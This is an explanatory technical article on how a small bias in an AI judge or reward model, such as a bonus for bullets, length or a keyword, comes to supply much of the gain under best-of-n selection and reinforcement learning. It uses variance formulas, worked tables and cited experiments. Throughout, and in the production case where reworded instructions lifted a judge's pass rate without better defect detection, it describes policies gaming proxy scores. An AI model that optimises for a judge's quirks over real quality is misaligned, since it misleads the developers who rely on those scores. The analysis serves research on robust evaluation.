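# How a small bias in an AI judge comes to dominate best-of-n and reinforcement learning selection

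## What does it mean for a judge's score to be quality plus a small bias?

An AI judge is a model that scores another model's outputs. Developers use judges because training a chatbot may require scores for millions of answers, and human graders are too slow and expensive to provide them all. But the judges' scores contain systematic errors. Many judges score answers higher for being long, using bold text and bullet points, or agreeing with the user, even when none of this makes the answer better.

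A small bonus for each bullet point won't change which of two finished chatbots scores higher on average if one is much more accurate and both format their answers in similar ways. The bonus becomes a problem when a developer uses the same score to pick one answer out of many or to train the chatbot, because both procedures favor whatever raises the score. If the chatbot can add bullet points more easily than it can become more accurate, bullet points may end up supplying most of the gain in score.

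### Judges, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The word "judge" covers two kinds of model. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a single number as a score. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model until preferred answers tend to score higher. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that people will prefer one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model prompted to grade an answer to a given question. In both cases, the score is what OpenAI calls a proxy objective, an easy-to-measure substitute for what the developer cares about.

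The model that writes the answers is the policy. Its starting version, before anyone has optimized it against the judge, is the reference policy.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the reference policy. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, has the judge score each one, and keeps the answer with the highest score. The top of the score distribution therefore matters far more than the middle. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at n = 64, about half of the winners come from above the 99th percentile.

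Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In the basic recipe that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers first train a model that can follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally they let the policy write answers, score these with the reward model, and update the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the reward is only a proxy, Lambert adds, the optimization needs some restraint. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref:

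D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sum is over all possible answers y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy answers a question with bullets 10% of the time and in plain prose otherwise, and training reverses these proportions. The divergence is then 0.9 · log 9 − 0.1 · log 9, or about 1.76 nats. Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of outputs, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, so best-of-16 shifts it about as far (1.84 nats). Larger divergences quickly require an impractically large n, and OpenAI estimates that 10 nats would take an n of around 60,000.

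With the penalty in place, training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β holds the policy closer to its start. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the known solution to this problem:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(S(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt and S is the judge's score. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e², about 7.4. This factor is the same whether the extra point came from accuracy or from bullets.

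### The additive score

Take a factual question, such as why the sea has tides. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, assembled answers to factual questions out of true and false statements, and measured quality as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. Imagine a judge that gives one point for each net correct statement and then adds a tenth of a point for each bullet point. Its score is

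S = Q + bF

Q is quality, whatever the score ought to measure, in the judge's own units (here, net correct statements). F is the feature, a property of the answer that the judge rewards beyond its worth (here, the number of bullet points). The bias coefficient b is how much one more unit of F adds to the score when quality is fixed (here, 0.1). If bullets help a reader follow an explanation, that help belongs in Q, and only the excess reward belongs in bF. AI judges do seem to reward formatting beyond its worth, since two human annotators in *Judging the Judges* (2026) chose the markdown version of an answer 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

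A bonus of 0.1 per bullet can make a judge score the worse answer higher. Xu and colleagues state that the worse answer wins when the gap in quality is smaller than b, the bonus per unit of a feature, times the gap in that feature. For example, an answer with five net correct statements and no bullets scores 5.0. One with four net correct statements and twelve bullets scores 5.2 and wins, because the quality gap of 1 is smaller than 0.1 × 12 = 1.2.

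Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect selection. If the judge scores every answer about tides two points too high, best-of-n still picks the same winner, and Lamparth and colleagues note that the solution for reinforcement learning doesn't change either. Whether a bias is small therefore depends on σ_Q and σ_F, the standard deviations of quality and of the feature among one policy's answers to one prompt, as well as on the bonus per bullet. If the judge gives a tenth of a point per bullet and a full point per correct statement, and the policy's answers to the tides question typically differ by ten bullets and half a correct statement, then bσ_F is 1.0 and σ_Q is 0.5, so the bonus varies twice as much as quality does.

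The selected advantage is how much higher the selected or trained output scores than an average output of the reference policy. Because the score is a sum, the advantage splits the same way:

selected advantage = ΔQ + bΔF

ΔQ and ΔF are the differences in average quality and in the average feature between the optimized output and the reference policy's output.

### Three meanings of "the bias dominates"

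A claim that the bias dominates may refer to any of three quantities. The first is the bias share, which is bΔF divided by the selected advantage. It passes one half at the crossover, where the bonus starts to supply more of the gain than quality does. The second is the change in the feature in its own units, such as an increase from three bullets per answer to fifteen. The third is the quality forgone, which is how much better the output would have been if the same procedure had run on Q alone.

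These can differ greatly, as an example with two answers shows. Suppose the reference policy writes a plain answer (five net correct statements, no bullets, score 5.0) half the time and a bulleted answer the other half, and the judge always chooses between the two. The table shows four versions of the bulleted answer, with b = 0.1, and the judge picks the bulleted answer in all four cases.

| Bulleted answer | Its score | Selected advantage | Bias share | Bullets gained (ΔF) | Quality forgone |
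|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 5, 1 bullet | 5.1 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quality 5, 12 bullets | 6.2 | 0.6 | 100% | 6 | 0 |
| Quality 7, 12 bullets | 8.2 | 1.6 | 37.5% | 6 | 0 |
| Quality 4, 12 bullets | 5.2 | 0.1 | 600% | 6 | 1 |

An answer of quality 5 owes its whole advantage to the bonus, whether it has one bullet or twelve. The change in formatting is twelve times larger with twelve bullets, but the reader loses no correct statements in either case. An answer with twelve bullets and quality 7 has the same change in formatting as the twelve-bullet answer of quality 5, but its bias share is only 37.5%. If the answer with twelve bullets has quality 4, the share is 600%, because the bonus has to make up for a fall in quality as well as supply the gain. That figure sounds worse than the loss of one correct statement it describes.

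A biased judge can also forgo quality without making quality fall. Suppose we add a third candidate, so that the policy is equally likely to write a poor plain answer (quality 2, no bullets), a very good plain answer (quality 7, no bullets) and a good bulleted one (quality 6, twelve bullets). The scores are 2.0, 7.0 and 7.2, so the bulleted answer wins. Its quality is one point above the average of 5, so the output has improved by the usual test of progress. The bias share is 0.8 out of 1.8, or 44%, so by the first measure the bias hasn't taken over. But a judge with b = 0 would have picked the very good plain answer, which has one more correct statement.

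### The case for adding the bias on

Judges aren't designed to compute quality and then add a bonus, so treating a score as quality plus a small bias needs some justification. Part of the justification is that researchers have successfully built reward models this way, with one output for quality and a separate one for length in *ODIN* (2024) or for patterns such as bold words and list items in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024). The additive form also fits human graders. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang analysed votes from a site where people compare two models' answers. They fitted one strength coefficient per model plus additive coefficients for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect, and the model rankings shifted noticeably once the fit accounted for style.

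A more general argument is that every score has a best linear approximation. Lamparth and colleagues use this approximation to define a score's linear reliance on a set of features, which is the set of coefficients from regressing the score on those features over a fixed collection of answers. The remainder left by the regression has no linear relation to the features in that collection. Any score can therefore be written as a linear part plus a remainder, but it is an open question whether the remainder is quality.

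The bonus doesn't have to be linear either. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write the reward as a true reward plus a bias term, which may be any slowly varying function of one characteristic, such as length. Over a modest range, such a function is close to linear, so the bias is again approximately bF, with b as the local slope. The approximation gets worse as optimization pushes the policy toward answers with fifty bullets, where a real judge may well stop adding points for more bullets.

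The arithmetic gets much simpler if Q and F also vary independently among the answers to a prompt. But F is what remains after subtracting Q from the score, so if the judge has learned something only loosely related to quality, F will generally depend on Q. Independence is still a reasonable idea, because some properties raise an answer's score by making it better, like a correct statement about the Moon's pull, while others raise it for no good reason, like an upbeat tone, and the amounts of the two have no obvious connection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove several results about true utility plus independent error in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but concede that independence seems to fail in practice.

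The assumption that a feature is independent of quality probably fails worse for some features than for others. It is plausible for bullet points, because a policy can write the same statements as a list or as a paragraph, but much less plausible for length, because more correct statements take more words.

### Where the model strains

Length can be mostly bias in one dataset and partly quality in another. Xu and colleagues tried correcting judges for length on several public datasets. In one adversarial subset of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look more attractive, correcting for length and format raised agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%, though they used those labels to help fit the correction. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length lowered the judge's recall of the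 best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

This overlap distorts estimates of b. For a single feature, a regression of S on F gives b + Cov(Q, F)/Var(F), where the second term is the change in quality associated with each extra unit of the feature. If each extra bullet in the tides answers goes with 0.05 more net correct statements, an auditor will measure 0.15 instead of 0.10 and overstate the bias by half.

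More data of the same kind can't separate quality from bias, as Xu and colleagues prove for judges that compare answers in pairs. If every answer's quality rises by δF and b falls by δ, every score stays the same. A judge that adds a tenth of a point for bullets gives the same verdicts as an unbiased judge would if bullets really made answers a tenth of a point better. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons provided no evidence about how to divide scores between quality and bias. Writing the same content twice, once with the feature and once without, does help, because quality then cancels and the difference in score is b times the difference in F. Without such pairs, any published value of b depends on an assumption about quality, and this includes the coefficients Xu and colleagues fitted for fifteen judges on their factual questions. These run from 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, through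 values near zero for some frontier models, down to −0.98 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where a negative value means that the judge favours the terser answer. They are useful for comparing judges but shouldn't be taken as absolute amounts of bias.

A poor choice of F can also make the additive model fail. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini picked the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, but it gave lower scores to answers with obvious filler. If F is raw word count and b is positive, the additive model predicts a bonus in both cases, which is wrong for filler.

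The assumption of a single b may not hold either. Lamparth and colleagues stress that linear reliance depends on both the judge and the distribution of answers, so it can change between sets of prompts and during training as the policy's answers change. They retested the length correction of Huang and colleagues on five reward models. On general instructions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, the corrected correlations were negative for the four strongest reward models, while on school mathematics problems they were positive for all five. Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure is the wrong one to use for it.

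Scales with a top and a bottom cause a smaller distortion because an answer already near the maximum has little room left for a bonus. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) notes this for judges that give one of five verdicts. A more serious problem would arise if the size of the error depended on quality. Gui and colleagues show that if a judge's errors vary most on bad answers, best-of-n can do worse than picking an answer at random.

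## How does best-of-n divide its gain between quality and bias?

The easiest case to solve has none of these complications. Suppose that b is constant and that Q and F are independent and normally distributed among the answers to a prompt. Real answers fit these assumptions only roughly, but the assumptions give exact formulas.

### Splitting the winner's score

The calculation starts with how far the highest of n draws tends to lie above the average. For a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), call this expected maximum m_n. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The general formula is

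m_n = ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw falls below z. Growth is slow. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper about choosing among candidate machine-learning programs, proves that m_n never exceeds √(2 ln n). Going from 8 candidates to 1,024 multiplies it by only 2.3.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance σ_S² = σ_Q² + b²σ_F². The winner's expected score is therefore m_n·σ_S above the reference policy's mean, and this difference is the selected advantage.

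To see how much of the advantage is quality, take all the answers that score exactly two points above average. Some of them are unusually accurate and others have an unusual number of bullets. With independent normal Q and F, the average quality of this group exceeds the overall average by σ_Q²/σ_S² of the two points, and the bonus supplies the remaining b²σ_F²/σ_S². The same fractions apply to answers one point above average, or four. Best-of-n uses nothing but the scores, so a winner with a given score is on average like any other answer with that score. Multiplying the selected advantage by the two fractions gives

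quality gain: ΔQ = m_n · σ_Q² / σ_S

bias gain: bΔF = m_n · b²σ_F² / σ_S

In the tides example, σ_Q is 0.5 and bσ_F is 1.0, so σ_S is √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12. With 16 candidates, the winner scores 1.97 points above average, of which 0.39 is quality and 1.58 is bonus. Each bullet earns 0.1 points, so the winner has about 16 more bullets than the average answer and 0.39 more correct statements. An unbiased judge choosing from the same 16 answers would have picked one with 0.88 more correct statements than average.

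*Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves a slightly different form of the formula for quality, the product of m_n, the spread of quality, and the correlation between score and quality (here σ_Q/σ_S). It also notes that this is the breeder's equation from genetics. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest cattle gets heavier calves, and the improvement depends on how strictly the farmer selects, how much the cattle vary genetically, and how well an animal's weight reflects the genes it passes on. If some cattle are heavier because they were fed more, the farmer is partly selecting for feeding rather than genes.

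### The variance rule

Dividing the bias gain by the whole advantage gives the bias share:

bias share = b²σ_F² / (σ_Q² + b²σ_F²)

This is the fraction of the score's variance that comes from the bonus. It passes one half when bσ_F = σ_Q, that is, when the bonus varies as much as quality does among one policy's answers to one prompt.

The table shows the results for several ratios of the two spreads. "Quality gain kept" is the quality gain as a percentage of what an unbiased judge would achieve with the same candidates, and equals σ_Q/σ_S. The last column shows how often the judge would pick the better of two random answers to the same prompt. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* gives this accuracy as 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality.

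| bσ_F / σ_Q | Bias share | Quality gain kept | Better of two answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99.5% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 96% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 89% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 45% | 65% |
| 3 | 90% | 32% | 60% |

A bonus that varies a tenth as much as quality is harmless by any of these measures. But the share depends on the squares of b and σ_F, so it grows quickly as either increases. Tripling the bonus per bullet raises the share from 1% to 8%, and tripling it again raises it to about 45%. Tripling the spread of bullets with the same judge has the same effect.

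The spread is squared because it affects the gain in two ways. If the bonus varies half as much as quality, it has half as much influence on which answer wins, and the winners' bonuses are also drawn from a range half as wide. The bonus therefore contributes a quarter as much gain as quality does, which is 20% of the total, as shown in the table.

Many small biases can together supply a large share of the advantage, because the variances of independent biases add. Ten independent biases that each vary 0.3 times as much as quality have a combined variance of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, against 1 for quality. Any one of them alone would supply 8% of the advantage, but together they supply 47%. An audit that tested for each bias separately could easily pass this judge.

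The quality gain falls more slowly than the bias share rises. At the crossover, where half of the gain in score comes from bias, best-of-n still delivers 71% of the quality improvement that an unbiased judge would. The judge also still picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, which seems respectable, so pairwise accuracy is a rather forgiving test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions, normally distributed quality plus normally distributed error, to link a reward model's accuracy on pairs to the quality lost under best-of-n.

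### More candidates leave the share unchanged

The formula for the bias share doesn't include n, the number of candidates. In the normal case, the bias share is therefore the same at n = 4 as at n = 1,000, even though a larger n puts more pressure on the judge. The next table uses a policy whose answers have standard deviations of one correct statement and five bullets, with b still at 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5.

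| n | Quality gain | Bias gain | Extra bullets | Quality forgone | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.11 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 0.19 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 7.2 | 0.34 | 20% |

All the columns except the last roughly triple, because m_n multiplies each of them. Bullets rise from 2.3 above average to 7.2, and the amount of quality forgone grows too. But quality rises by the same factor, so the increase in bullets alone doesn't show that the bias is taking over.

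This is because average quality rises with the score along a straight line. Adding candidates can raise the winning score, but a point gained at the top of the range contains the same mixture of quality and bonus as a point gained in the middle. Gui and colleagues prove that when a judge's error is normal and independent of quality, the slope at any score equals the variance of quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the error. If quality is also normal, its variance is the same at every score, so the line is straight.

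If the bias share grows with n, something else must therefore be causing it, such as a limit on how good an answer can be, or a heavier-tailed distribution for the feature the judge favors than for quality.

Bias makes up the same share of the gain however many candidates are drawn, so drawing more can't correct a biased judge, though it can partly compensate for one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* compares two judges that pick the better of two candidates 61.5% and 79.4% of the time. In the normal model, the weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match the quality that the stronger one gets from 8. If a single bias toward bullet points caused all of their errors, their bias shares would be about 88% and 36%. The weaker judge's pick would then be as good as the stronger judge's but have far more bullet points.

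### When quality and the feature move together

Because independence often seems to fail in practice, it's worth checking how much of this depends on it. A more general rule replaces variances with covariances. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that when training against a reward is light, the rate of a behavior changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Best-of-n follows the same rule exactly, at every n, if Q and F are jointly normal. The two covariances are

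Cov(Q, S) = σ_Q² + b·Cov(Q, F)

Cov(bF, S) = b²σ_F² + b·Cov(Q, F)

Correlation between quality and bullets adds the same term to both gains, so they are still equal when bσ_F = σ_Q. (The exception is a perfect negative correlation, where equal spreads cancel and every answer gets the same score.) Correlation does change the bias share at other ratios of bσ_F to σ_Q. At a ratio of 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share from 8% to 17%. At a ratio of 2, it lowers the share from 80% to 71%.

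Negative correlation is more worrying because, if answers with more bullets tend to be worse, the extra term reduces the quality gain. A large enough bonus can eliminate the gain, though not below the crossover. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that when a goal and a proxy's error are both normal and the goal has the larger variance (here, σ_Q > bσ_F), optimizing the proxy also optimizes the goal, even if the goal and the error are correlated.

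### The same formula for random noise

The split is older than the current concern with AI judges' biases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived it for a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise. They were studying Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The mildest version of the law is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. With Q for the true reward and bF in the place of the noise, their identity is

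E[Q | S = s] = E[Q] + (s − E[S]) · σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + b²σ_F²)

Gao and colleagues interpret this as optimization being split between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. The identity also implies that true reward always rises with the score, so when they saw it fall in experiments, they concluded that some other effect was also present.

A second theorem suits small biases better. Quality still has to be normal, but the noise can have any shape within narrow bounds, and the identity then holds approximately. This matters because many features are far from normally distributed. Suppose half of a policy's answers open with a bold heading, the judge adds 0.2 for it, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The bonus has a variance of 0.01, so the rule predicts a bias share of about 1%. Calculating the share directly for a yes-or-no feature at n = 100 also gives about 1%.

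Gao and colleagues also note that longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, and that a reward model may then learn to reward length itself. Selection then produces longer answers whose extra length doesn't improve them. They expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, which supports treating a bias as though it were noise.

### What makes a bias different from noise

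A bias and a noise term with the same variance reduce the winners' quality by the same amount. But noise raises scores at random, so the winners have nothing in common except their somewhat higher quality. A bonus for bullets raises the scores of answers with more bullets on every prompt, so the winners also tend to have more bullets. At the crossover, a short calculation shows that a fraction n/(n+1) of the winners have more bullets than the policy's average answer, and the same fraction are better than average in quality. This fraction is 80% for best-of-4 and 94% for best-of-16. Even with a ratio of 0.3, where the bias share is only 8%, about 70% of best-of-16 winners have more bullets than average.

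Grading the winner again also separates noise from bias. If noise helped an answer win, its second score will tend to be lower, because the noise differs each time. The bonus from bias recurs with every grading, so a biased judge will keep favoring the same answer.

For the same reason, averaging several gradings removes noise but not bias, and can even make the bias more visible. With the policy from the second table and a judge whose random noise has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 gains 1.18 correct statements and 2.9 bullets. Averaging enough gradings to remove the noise raises these gains to 1.58 and 3.9. Both grow by the same factor because the noise was weakening selection for correct statements and bullets alike.

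*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a bias that persisted in three reward models designed to be robust. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, similar in content, with only one containing the keyword "AI". An ordinary reward model gave the answers with the keyword an average score of 5.84, against 5.23 for the others, and scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of pairs. The three robust models also favored the keyword. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, had the strongest preference, at 96.8% of pairs. Averaging may have removed differences among the models and left the bias they shared, though the test wasn't designed to show this.

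Training a reward model filters errors in a similar way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on how human raters' temporary condition affects their judgments, argues that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. But the reward model can learn errors that all point in one direction as though they were part of what people want. If that's right, training removes much of the raters' noise before selection begins but leaves much of their bias.

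### How closely real judges follow the formula

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested whether selection by a reward model behaves like choosing among normal variables with imperfect information. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and measured the results with a much larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve fitted the best-of-n results with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several cases (0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest reward model), so the experiment is stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly than that the variables are normal.

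*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests this more directly. It derives the "quality gain kept" column for any judge with normally distributed errors, showing that the fraction kept equals the correlation between score and quality within a prompt, whatever n is. In the paper's experiment, five LLM judges chose among four answers to each of about 500 prompts, with quality measured by stored reference scores. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and kept 69% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and kept 19%. All five judges came within about six percentage points of the prediction, even though most of them gave tied scores to more than half of the pairs of answers.

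These figures include every kind of error, so they give only an upper limit on the bias share. A correlation of 0.70 means that about half of the variance in GPT-5.2's scores within a prompt was unrelated to the reference scores. Some of that variance will have been noise and some a mixture of biases. The reference scores are also an imperfect measure of quality.

In Landesberg's largest test, GPT-5 judged answers to 5,000 prompts, and the share of the possible gain it achieved depended heavily on the candidates. It achieved 21% when choosing among four answers from broadly similar models, and 67% when the comparisons also included deliberately unhelpful answers.

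## What makes a feature cheap to vary?

The bias share depends on how much the candidates vary, so a judge can be safe for comparing finished models but unsafe for choosing among one model's answers, even if it gives the same bonus per bullet in both cases.

### One judge, two comparisons

Suppose b is 0.1. A developer first uses the judge to compare finished models by their average scores over many prompts. Across these models, average quality and the average number of bullets each have a standard deviation of 1. The developer then uses the same judge to choose among one model's answers to one prompt, where the standard deviation is 0.3 for quality and 3 for bullets.

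| What the judge compares | Spread of quality | Spread of bullets | Spread of the bonus | Bonus as a share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| One model's answers to one prompt | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 50% |

Knowledge should vary more between finished models than among one model's answers to a prompt, because models differ in size and training, while one model's answers all draw on the same knowledge. The number of bullets can instead vary more among one model's answers than between models' averages. A model may use two bullets in one answer and nine in the next, but these differences mostly cancel in an average over hundreds of prompts.

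Selection can also make the judge's evaluations misleading. With these numbers, best-of-16 raises quality by 0.37 points and adds 3.7 bullets, which earn another 0.37. If the developer then uses the same judge to compare the selected outputs with those of other finished models, the measured improvement will be about 0.75, twice the real one. The bonus for bullets was harmless in earlier evaluations only because nobody had optimized any of the models against this judge.

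Some real features, such as length, don't fit the example. For *CASTILLO*, Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) collected ten answers per prompt from each of 13 open models. Average length differed by several hundred tokens between models, while the typical spread among one model's answers to one prompt ranged from a few dozen tokens to a couple of hundred. Length therefore varies at least as much between models as among one model's answers to the same prompt, so a bonus for length can distort evaluation too. This is consistent with how Chatbot Arena's rankings shifted when analysts accounted for style.

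An audit that pools answers to all prompts can miss the difference between using a judge to benchmark models and using it to choose an answer. In Landesberg's largest test, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Within-prompt differences accounted for 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% in the reference scores. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which both scores were high or both were low, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg accepts that the pooled figure may still suit a developer who only wants to benchmark models.

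A judge can also be better at choosing between answers to the same prompt but worse at choosing among answers to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the models without it picked the better of two answers to the same prompt slightly more often (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each model selected the best 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers these models kept had human ratings 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

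### Spread among the answers a policy already writes

A feature is cheap to vary if the policy can change it widely without making its answers much less probable or changing their quality. "Cheap" can mean that the policy's answers already differ a lot in the feature, that an extra unit of it makes an answer only slightly less probable, or that one learned habit can add it to every answer.

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the policy already writes, so only a feature's existing spread matters. Length varies substantially. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues found that the standard deviation of length among answers to one prompt averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, drew 16 answers per prompt from two models and found typical deviations of 11.5% to 18.2% from the median length.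 On six example prompts, the longest answer was two to four times the median length.

Quality can also vary substantially among answers to the same question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on tests that mark each answer right or wrong. At ordinary sampling settings, random variation among answers to the same question usually added more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions did. Wang also fitted a distribution to models' chances of success on different questions. For a model that is right half the time overall, this distribution implies a standard deviation in correctness of about 0.35 within a question.

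Training data suggest similar values. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports the average of 1/σ for groups of eight answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward within a group. Counting only groups with both right and wrong answers, the averages correspond to a σ of roughly 0.41 on easy prompts and 0.35 on a set of hard ones.

These figures give a rough estimate of the length bonus needed to reach the crossover. Suppose answers average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 30%, or 120 tokens, and correctness has a standard deviation of 0.38. If the judge gives one point for a correct answer, the crossover is at 0.38/120, or about 0.32 points per 100 tokens. The bonus for an extra 100 tokens would have to be about a third of the reward for a correct answer, which isn't a small bias. The inputs come from different models and tasks, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate,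 but it suggests that length alone doesn't always vary enough for a slight bias to dominate.

The result changes when the policy always succeeds or always fails on a problem, because correctness then doesn't vary. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 190 problems in a mathematics benchmark on which a small model's 512 answers were all right or all wrong. If quality means only correctness, any positive bonus for length will supply 100% of the selected advantage on such problems, however small b is. A bias can therefore dominate selection on the easiest and hardest prompts while quality still supplies most of the gain elsewhere.

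Published figures for bullets, bold text or hedges are harder to find. A direct test would count these features in repeated answers to the same prompt and check whether each answer is correct.

### The probability cost of an extra unit

Reinforcement learning isn't limited to the answers in a small sample, so how far the policy must shift its probabilities to favor a feature matters more. KL divergence measures this shift. If a fraction p of the reference policy's answers have some property, a new policy that writes only those answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the reference policy.

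Suppose that after each bullet the policy adds another with probability 0.8. Requiring one more bullet then takes ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If each bullet is worth 0.1 points, this gains 0.45 points per nat. Now suppose that one answer in a hundred correctly explains why there is a second tidal bulge on the far side of the Earth, and that this explanation is worth one point. Including it in every answer takes 4.6 nats and raises average quality by 0.99 points, or 0.21 points per nat. Adding a bullet therefore gains about twice as many points per nat, even though a bullet is worth only a tenth as much as the explanation.

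But if a quarter of the answers already contain the explanation, including it every time takes only 1.39 nats and raises average quality by 0.75 points, or 0.54 points per nat. Improving quality then yields more per nat than exploiting the bias. A bias is most dangerous where the policy is rarely correct, because making it reliably correct there takes more nats.

The spread of a normally distributed quantity determines how much KL divergence a given shift in its average requires. A shift of k standard deviations, with the spread unchanged, takes k²/2 nats. In the table's second row, a gain of 0.3 points requires a shift of one standard deviation in either quality or bullets, so it takes half a nat either way, which also explains why that row is at the crossover.

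This link does not hold for rare features. A stock phrase that appears in one answer in a thousand has a tiny spread, and best-of-16 has only a 1.6% chance of drawing an answer that contains it. Reinforcement learning could still put the phrase in every answer with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original model, and it will do so if the judge's reward for the phrase is large enough.

Researchers often assert that superficial features are easier to change than quality. *From Lists to Emojis* states that changing the format is usually easier than improving the content. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argues that optimization shifts toward surface features because they are easier to generate than better reasoning. Neither paper measures how much easier. Published estimates of the nats per added bullet, sentence or hedge are hard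 to find, although anyone who can sample from a policy could make a rough one, for instance by comparing the number of answers that have at least three bullets with the number that have at least four.

### One habit for every prompt

Once a policy learns to add bullets, it can add them to every answer, whereas a fact about tides helps only with questions about tides. Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts. Adding three bullets raises the score by 0.3 on every prompt, for a total of 300 points. Learning why there are two tidal bulges might raise the score by one point, but only on five prompts. The policy will probably learn to add bullets much sooner because training rewards them on every prompt.

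This advantage means the policy needs fewer examples and fewer updates for each point gained. It doesn't reduce the KL divergence penalty, which applies to every prompt where the policy adds bullets. Best-of-n doesn't have this advantage, because it learns nothing from one prompt that it could use on the next.

The clearest example comes from rewriting a model's instructions instead of training it. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a production system in which a judge checked a model's explanations for the defects it identified. One edit to the model's standing instructions, which applied to every later input, led it to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This is one case, which Wahi reports from earlier work, and it doesn't measure how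 much effort an equally large improvement in precision would have taken.

Some improvements in quality also carry over between prompts. A habit of checking arithmetic could help with thousands of questions. Bullets therefore have a larger advantage when better answers depend on separate pieces of knowledge than when they depend on a general skill.

### Effort and gaming in economics

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the same problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* models a worker who divides effort among several tasks and an employer who pays for measured results. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra strain. If an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the task, every task that gets any effort must pay the same per hour. A task the employer can't measure pays nothing, so any bonus for a measured task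 will draw all the effort away from the unmeasured one.

Their example is a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail can't. They prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, assuming that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and that the contractor will do some work willingly without a bonus. The conclusion weakens if tasks support each other. In their discussion of teachers, bonuses for test results become more attractive if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

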